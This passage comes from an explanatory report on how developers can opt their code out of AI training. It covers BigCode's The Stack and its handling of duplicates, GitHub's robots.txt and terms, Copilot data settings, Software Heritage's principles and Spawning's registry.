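As in the second version, the dataset includes files with no detected licence but excludes copyleft files. The full corpus also contains emails, passwords and access keys as crawled, and Hugging Face leaves users to remove them. A late removal can therefore do more harm in the full corpus than in the training set to people who opt out because their code contains personal information.

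### Copies that survive an opt-out

An author's opt-out may not remove other people's copies of a file. Suppose an author publishes sort.py in repository A under the MIT licence, and someone else copies it unchanged into repository B. The author then opts out, and the next release drops repository A. Whether the copy in repository B remains depends on how the dataset handles duplicates.

#### In the first version

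BigCode stored each distinct file once, identifying duplicates by their hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. This reduced 51.76 billion files to 5.28 billion, so each distinct file appeared about ten times on average. Widely copied libraries probably account for much of the duplication, but copying is clearly common.

The single stored copy of sort.py therefore belongs to both repositories. BigCode kept a file if at least one repository containing it had a permissive licence. Once A is gone, the result depends on B:

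- If B has a permissive licence, sort.py still qualifies and stays in the dataset.
- If B has a copyleft licence or none, no qualifying repository is left and sort.py should drop out.

The author could easily miss the first outcome. When a file appears in several qualifying repositories, the dataset lists only the repository name that comes first alphabetically. After she opts out, that name would belong to somebody else's project, so the lookup tool would not find the file under her username.

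#### In the third version

The third version includes files without a licence, so sort.py can now stay in the full corpus even if B has none. The training set is more complicated because Hugging Face keeps only one file from each group of near-duplicates.

To find near-duplicates, the software breaks each file into overlapping sequences of five tokens. It then estimates the Jaccard similarity of two files, which is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences across both. Suppose B's owner has edited a few lines, and the two files now have 200 sequences each and share 180. Together they have 200 + 200 − 180 = 220 distinct sequences, so their similarity is 180/220, or about 0.82. The third version groups files at 0.7 or above, so it would treat these two as duplicates. BigCode's original threshold was 0.85, so the first version would probably have kept both.

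From each group, Hugging Face keeps the file whose repository has the most stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. It breaks ties by the number of forks (copies of a repository made on GitHub), then by whether the licence is permissive, then by the repository's age.

If B has more stars than A, the training set never included the author's copy, so her opt-out changes nothing. If A has more stars, the result depends on when Hugging Face removes it. If Hugging Face removes A before choosing a file from each group, B's copy takes its place. If it removes A from the finished training set without choosing again, neither copy remains. Hugging Face documents that it applies opt-outs before release, but not whether it does so before or after choosing the files.

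Forks cause the same problem. A participant in *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"* asked how the dataset treats them. Hugging Face downloaded a fork only if it had at least five stars, which excluded most casual copies. A popular fork is in the dataset as a separate repository with its own owner, so the original author can't opt it out.

The third version can also include code whose author previously had no need to opt out. Suppose repository A is under the GPL, and the owner of repository B copies sort.py from it but not the licence file. Hugging Face looks for licences only in files with names such as LICENSE, COPYING or README, so it would miss a GPL notice at the top of sort.py itself. It would treat B's copy as unlicensed and include it in the dataset. The first version would have included the copy only if B had a permissive licence.

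#### Removing every copy

Hugging Face already has most of the information it would need to trace copies. For each distinct file, the full corpus lists every repository that contains it. It also gives near-duplicates a shared group number and records which repository each fork came from. A fairly simple search would find every copy of sort.py to remove.

Deciding who may ask for this is much harder. If any owner could withdraw a file from every repository, someone who had copied a popular library could remove the original. The age of a repository is a clue to who wrote the code, but the author may have moved it to GitHub long after other people had copied it. B's owner also has a claim, because the MIT licence allowed the copying and they may be happy for models to train on the project. BigCode's owner-only rule avoids these disputes but leaves copies in place.

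### Models already trained

Removing a file from a dataset does not change a model already trained on that file. BigCode's largest StarCoder2 model went through its training data about four and a half times, so an average file will have changed the model's weights several times. Hughes and colleagues wrote in 2023 that removing specific information from trained weights "remains an open technical challenge", which is why BigCode tried to remove personal details before training.

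Retraining without the file would work, but it is expensive. Training StarCoderBase, the main model of the first StarCoder generation, took 320,256 GPU hours, or about 26 days on the 512 GPUs BigCode used. Repeating that every three months would have been a heavy expense for a research project, and each new model would have been almost the same as the last.

Other organizations would have to make the same decision for their own models. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* names Nvidia and the software company JetBrains among those that trained on earlier versions of The Stack. The terms of use don't require them to retrain, and BigCode can't recall the StarCoder models that people have already downloaded.

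The delay to v1.3 made the opt-outs less effective because an opt-out can affect only models trained after it is applied. The first version has no code from after 2022, and a company that wants a model to know current programming tools will now prefer the third. The first version is still popular, with 23,755 downloads in a month on its main page, so the late removals will keep some code out of some future models, but most of the models that will ever be trained on it probably already exist.

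## Opt-outs for code outside The Stack

A request to BigCode removes a developer's code from later versions of The Stack but does not affect companies that collect code from GitHub themselves. No other maker of code datasets or models is known to check BigCode's list. The requests are public issues, so a program could quickly gather all the usernames. But their pre-filled text mentions only The Stack, and nothing obliges anyone else to check them.

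An opt-out does reach other organizations that train on the dataset itself. A company that trained on the second version left out the code of everyone who had opted out by November 2023, even if it didn't know who they were. Anyone who wants that version must accept the terms in Hugging Face's *The Stack v2*, which repeat the first version's rule about updating. The files came from the Software Heritage archive, so downloading them in bulk also requires an agreement with the archive and with Inria, the French research institute that supports it. The third version includes the code, so its users don't need to deal with the archive.

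### GitHub's robots.txt

A developer can't keep crawlers out of her repository by adding a robots.txt file to it. The repository is a set of pages inside GitHub's site, so crawlers will copy the file like any other.

*AI Readiness*, a tool that grades websites on how well they serve AI agents, recorded GitHub's own file on June 24, 2026. The file begins by asking anyone who wants to crawl GitHub to get in touch, and mentions its API, a separate interface for programs. These are a few of the rules for crawlers that GitHub hasn't named:

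```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /*/tree/
Disallow: /*/archive/
Disallow: /*/raw/
Disallow: /ekansa/Open-Context-Data
```

An asterisk in a path stands for any characters, so the first three rules disallow crawling of folder listings, archive downloads and raw copies of files in every repository. The rules don't seem to be aimed at AI, because the same group also covers branch comparisons and lists of people who starred a project. The scan found no rules specifically for AI crawlers, so the general group applies to them.

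The last rule closes a single repository, and the file has a few others like it, so GitHub can evidently block crawlers from one person's work when it chooses to. In a position paper for a workshop of the Internet Architecture Board, which advises the IETF, GitHub explained why it does not offer this to everyone. Its policy staff, Mike Linksvayer and Felix Reda, thought it impractical for a platform to express its users' opt-outs in robots.txt, because users' preferences differ from each other's and from the platform's. They also mentioned the file's limited size and the risk of blocking search engines and other crawlers unrelated to AI.

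At the current level of demand, these objections are weaker than they look. GitHub could address the rules only to AI crawlers. Under the standard, crawlers must read at least the first 500 kibibytes of a robots.txt file, enough for about 17,000 rules of 30 characters each. That leaves room for one rule for each of the 1,664 issues that developers had opened with BigCode by February 2026, but not for the number of requests that might arrive if GitHub put an opt-out button on everyone's settings page.

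A more serious limitation is that a collector can copy a repository with Git or request it through the API, and neither method checks robots.txt.

GitHub can also change the rules for all its users at once. In *Are all repo contents prevented from being crawled by search engines?*, the user zhiliangxu noticed that GitHub's robots.txt blocked crawlers from the contents of every repository. According to the reply, GitHub had updated the file in May to block all crawling and was reversing the change. For those months, millions of owners had an opt-out that they had not requested and probably did not know about.

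### What GitHub lets others collect

GitHub's new terms of service took effect on April 27, 2026. Under one clause, anyone who contributes to a public repository directs GitHub to make the content accessible to everyone on the internet. Unless another clause specifically provides otherwise, the terms do not restrict third parties' lawful use of that content. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, shows the public-repository clause as an addition to the previous version, from 2020.

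GitHub's acceptable use policies may restrict AI training. They allow researchers to use public, non-personal information if they publish the results with open access, and archivists to use public information for archiving. They don't list training a commercial model among the permitted uses.

But other parts of GitHub's terms assume that such training happens. A reciprocity clause applies to companies with at least 700 million monthly users that automatically collect public content from GitHub to train commercial AI. It requires them to waive any terms that would stop GitHub from collecting their public data, but it does not forbid their own collection. The clause protects GitHub's supply of data and gives nothing to the developers whose code these companies collect. Together, these provisions make it unlikely that GitHub would act against a company just for training on public code.

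The policies are more helpful on personal information. Anyone who collects it from GitHub agrees to respond promptly to removal requests from GitHub's users. A developer whose files contain her name and email address could cite this rule in a removal request to a dataset maker unconnected to BigCode. She would first have to find out that the maker had her files, and if it ignored her, she would have to rely on GitHub to act.

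### How GitHub trains on its users' code

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is one of the companies whose AI training a developer might want to opt out of. Its assistant, Copilot, suggests code as people type. According to an older GitHub guide, Copilot's models came from OpenAI and were trained on public sources, including code in GitHub's public repositories.

The 2020 terms let GitHub store, parse and display users' content as necessary to provide and improve its service, but not use it outside that service, apart from some archiving. Under the 2026 terms, users license GitHub and its affiliates, including Microsoft, to train AI models on their content. ConductAtlas' *GitHub Terms of Service* shows the new terms still in place on October 21, 2026.

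GitHub has no setting for refusing training on public code. Its licence ends if a developer removes the content, unless other users have forked it. She can therefore keep her code out of GitHub's future training only by removing it from public view, and any forks will remain.

The setting GitHub does offer covers what it calls interaction data, which Copilot gathers while someone uses it. On March 25, 2026, in GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), the company announced that it would train on this data from April 24 unless users opted out. In a separate post, GitHub listed what it might use, including:

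- prompts and the code shown to the model
- suggestions that the user accepted or edited
- code around the cursor
- file names, the structure of the repository and the user's movements through it

| Material | May GitHub train on it? | How to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Code in a public repository | Yes | No setting; the owner has to remove the code or make it private |
| Interaction data from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ | Yes, by default | A switch in the account's privacy settings |
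| Interaction data from Copilot Business and Enterprise | No | Not needed |
| Code stored in a private repository | No, except what a Copilot user supplies while working | The same switch covers what the user supplies |

The last row is why GitHub refers to private repositories "at rest". GitHub doesn't train on the stored files, but Copilot has to read some of them to help someone working on them, and those excerpts count as interaction data.

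Each Copilot user controls their own opt-out. If the owner of a private repository opts out but a collaborator doesn't, GitHub may still train on the excerpts that Copilot reads during the collaborator's sessions. BigCode, by contrast, lets the repository's owner decide and gives contributors no say.

GitHub's opt-out for interaction data works better than most. GitHub kept the choices of people who had already turned off an earlier data-collection setting, and it says that opt-outs accompany any data it passes to Microsoft for training. Few web opt-out signals stay with the data when it is passed on. GitHub can do this much more easily because it controls the editor tool, the account and the training data. The opt-out applies only from the day the user chooses it.

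A developer who turns off AI training in her GitHub account settings may reasonably think that the opt-out covers her public repositories, but the terms specifically exclude them.

In the European Economic Area and the UK, GitHub's legal ground for using personal data to develop AI is its "legitimate interest", and users can object. An objection could cover names and email addresses in public files, but it wouldn't obviously extend to the code around them.

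### A refusal inside the repository

In *Opt-out form*, Clem, who was defending Hugging Face, agreed with the developer who wanted a robots.txt for repositories that it would be great to create one, along with an opt-in dataset, and asked whether anyone could lead the work. Nobody in the thread volunteered. Another participant hoped that Hugging Face would help design a new family of open-source licences, since Apache 2.0 was about 20 years old and could not have been written with language models in mind.

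Almaer, a blogger, proposed a robots.txt for Git before the argument about AI training began. It was meant for bots that offer improvements to other people's projects, for example by compressing images. Project owners would have listed which bots were welcome, which weren't, and which branches bots could look at.

GitHub supports a version of this idea too. Linksvayer and Reda wanted a standard for declaring opt-outs inside the repository, so that they work whichever company hosts the code. They preferred this to a registry of individual files. Open Future (2024), a European policy group, uses the term "location-based" for methods that cover everything at a web address, of which robots.txt is the most widely used. Unit-based methods give each work its own entry, usually identified by a fingerprint or metadata. Linksvayer and Reda argued that code changes too often for this, because renaming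 a variable alters a program's text without altering what it does.

Their argument is strong against exact fingerprints but weaker against the near-duplicate matching that Hugging Face already uses to build The Stack. That matching would recognise a file even if someone had renamed a few variables. A registry could use the same technique, though it would sometimes match files that two people had written independently from the same template.

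A file in the repository would have a clear advantage over robots.txt because every fork and full download of the code would include it. But it would be lost when someone copied a single source file into another project, or when a dataset maker stored files separately from their repositories. Someone would also have to decide who may add it. Linksvayer and Reda raise the problem of projects with many authors but do not offer a solution.

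They also doubt that a developer who uses a permissive licence can opt out. Open licences typically don't let an author add personal restrictions, so in their view a reservation under Article 4 of the EU copyright directive is incompatible with one. This is a good argument against a binding refusal, because a licence that allows everything except training is no longer permissive, but a developer can still ask for their code to be left out. BigCode removes MIT-licensed code when the owner asks, without disputing that the licence allows its use.

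GitHub's terms would limit the effect of such a file even if collectors began reading it, because users have already licensed their code to GitHub for training. GitHub told the workshop that it was interested in a standard that met developers' needs, but it also insisted that platforms should not have to enforce opt-outs against other companies. Unless GitHub changed its terms, the standard would not bind GitHub or, through GitHub, anyone else.

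### Software Heritage's conditions

The archive behind the second version of The Stack, Software Heritage, launched in 2016 with the aim of preserving all software. In October 2023, Software Heritage (2023) published three principles for training language models on the archive:

1. Developers should release the resulting models under a suitable open licence, with the documentation and tools needed to use them.
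2. They should identify the initial training data precisely, for example by publishing the archive's identifier for each item.
3. Where possible, authors should have a way to exclude their archived code before training begins.

The principle on exclusion is the loosest of these. Under it, each model developer sets up its own procedure and doesn't have to honor requests that authors have already made elsewhere. Another project could follow the principles and still ignore BigCode's list, as long as it offered its own opt-out. The exclusion also covers only the training data, so an author whose request succeeds still has her code in the archive, where other organizations can find it.

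Software Heritage has little power over people who disregard the principles. It promises only to consider working with organizations that commit to them, and notes that anyone can obtain the data from the archive. Some members of Guix, a free software project, were angry with Software Heritage. The programmer Ludovic Courtès wrote on the project's mailing list that anyone can use the archive for any purpose, and that Hugging Face had chosen to follow the principles when it could have scraped the code without asking.

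The archive has some influence over organizations that need its help, such as those that want to download The Stack v2 in bulk. It has the least influence over the companies that worry many developers most. A company that keeps its models private could not accept the open licensing condition, and it doesn't need to, because it can collect the same public code from GitHub.

Software Heritage's *Pioneering the Future of Code Preservation and AI with StarCoder2* (February 2024) welcomed BigCode's model as the first to be built on the archive in full agreement with the principles. Slides from the archive, *Open code LLMs and Software Heritage*, cited StarCoder2 as evidence that the archive wasn't asking too much. StarCoder2 does show that a competitive open model is possible under these conditions. But BigCode had published its data and offered an opt-out before the principles existed, so its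 compliance is weak evidence that they can change anyone's behavior.

### Spawning's registry

Spawning, a company that works on consent for AI training, intended its Do Not Train registry to replace separate opt-out lists for each dataset with one list that any developer could choose to check. Artists could use Spawning's search tool, Have I Been Trained, to find their pictures in LAION-5B, the dataset of image links at the center of the Kneschke case, and mark them as opted out.

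In December 2022 Spawning announced that Stability AI would take the opt-outs into account for the third version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. By March 2023 the registry had 80 million entries. Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) reports that people had opted out only about 40,000 of these works individually. The rest came through platforms such as ArtStation and large rightholders such as Shutterstock.

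According to The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data*, the 80 million images were about 3% of the more than two billion LAION images that Stable Diffusion used. Without the opt-outs from platforms and large rightholders, the share would have been about 0.002%, close to the 0.003% of files that BigCode removed from the second version of The Stack. The two figures count different things, but they suggest that BigCode's numbers are low largely because it had no partner like ArtStation, which for code would most obviously be GitHub.

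In early 2024, Spawning's *In the EU, Opt-outs Are the Way Forward* reported that Stability AI had kept its promise and removed the opted-out images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 3 and Stable Cascade. It named Hugging Face as a partner too, but didn't describe what Hugging Face did with the registry. Spawning predicted that other large developers would follow, but it had a commercial interest in saying so, and Stability AI is the only company it credited with removing images from a model's training data.

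Spawning also published datadiligence, a free software package that checks for opt-outs while a developer prepares training data. The developer enters a list of web addresses, and the package returns the ones they may use. It looks for entries in Spawning's registry, for a header that the art site DeviantArt sends with its pages, and for refusals stored in a file's metadata. Because the check happens at this stage, developers don't have to wait for a new release, as they do with The Stack. None of the three methods is designed for code repositories, and the package does not check BigCode's opt-out list.

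Spawning's own signal file for websites, ai.txt, has barely spread. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, found it on four of 502 publishers' sites (*/ai.txt*).

In September 2025, Common Crawl (2025) published a simpler kind of shared list, containing every legal opt-out request it had received. This was partly to inform people who train on its archive and might not know about the requests. Common Crawl has since marked the announcement as obsolete.

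It is unclear whether Spawning's registry still works. The *Spawning Do Not Train Registry* entry on datalicenses.pages.dev, a catalogue of data-licensing projects, describes the public site as under maintenance and gives September 2025 as the date of its latest update. The datasets on Spawning's Hugging Face page last changed in July 2025. If the service has stopped, datadiligence could still read the headers and metadata that come with each picture, but it could not look up the 80 million works in the registry.
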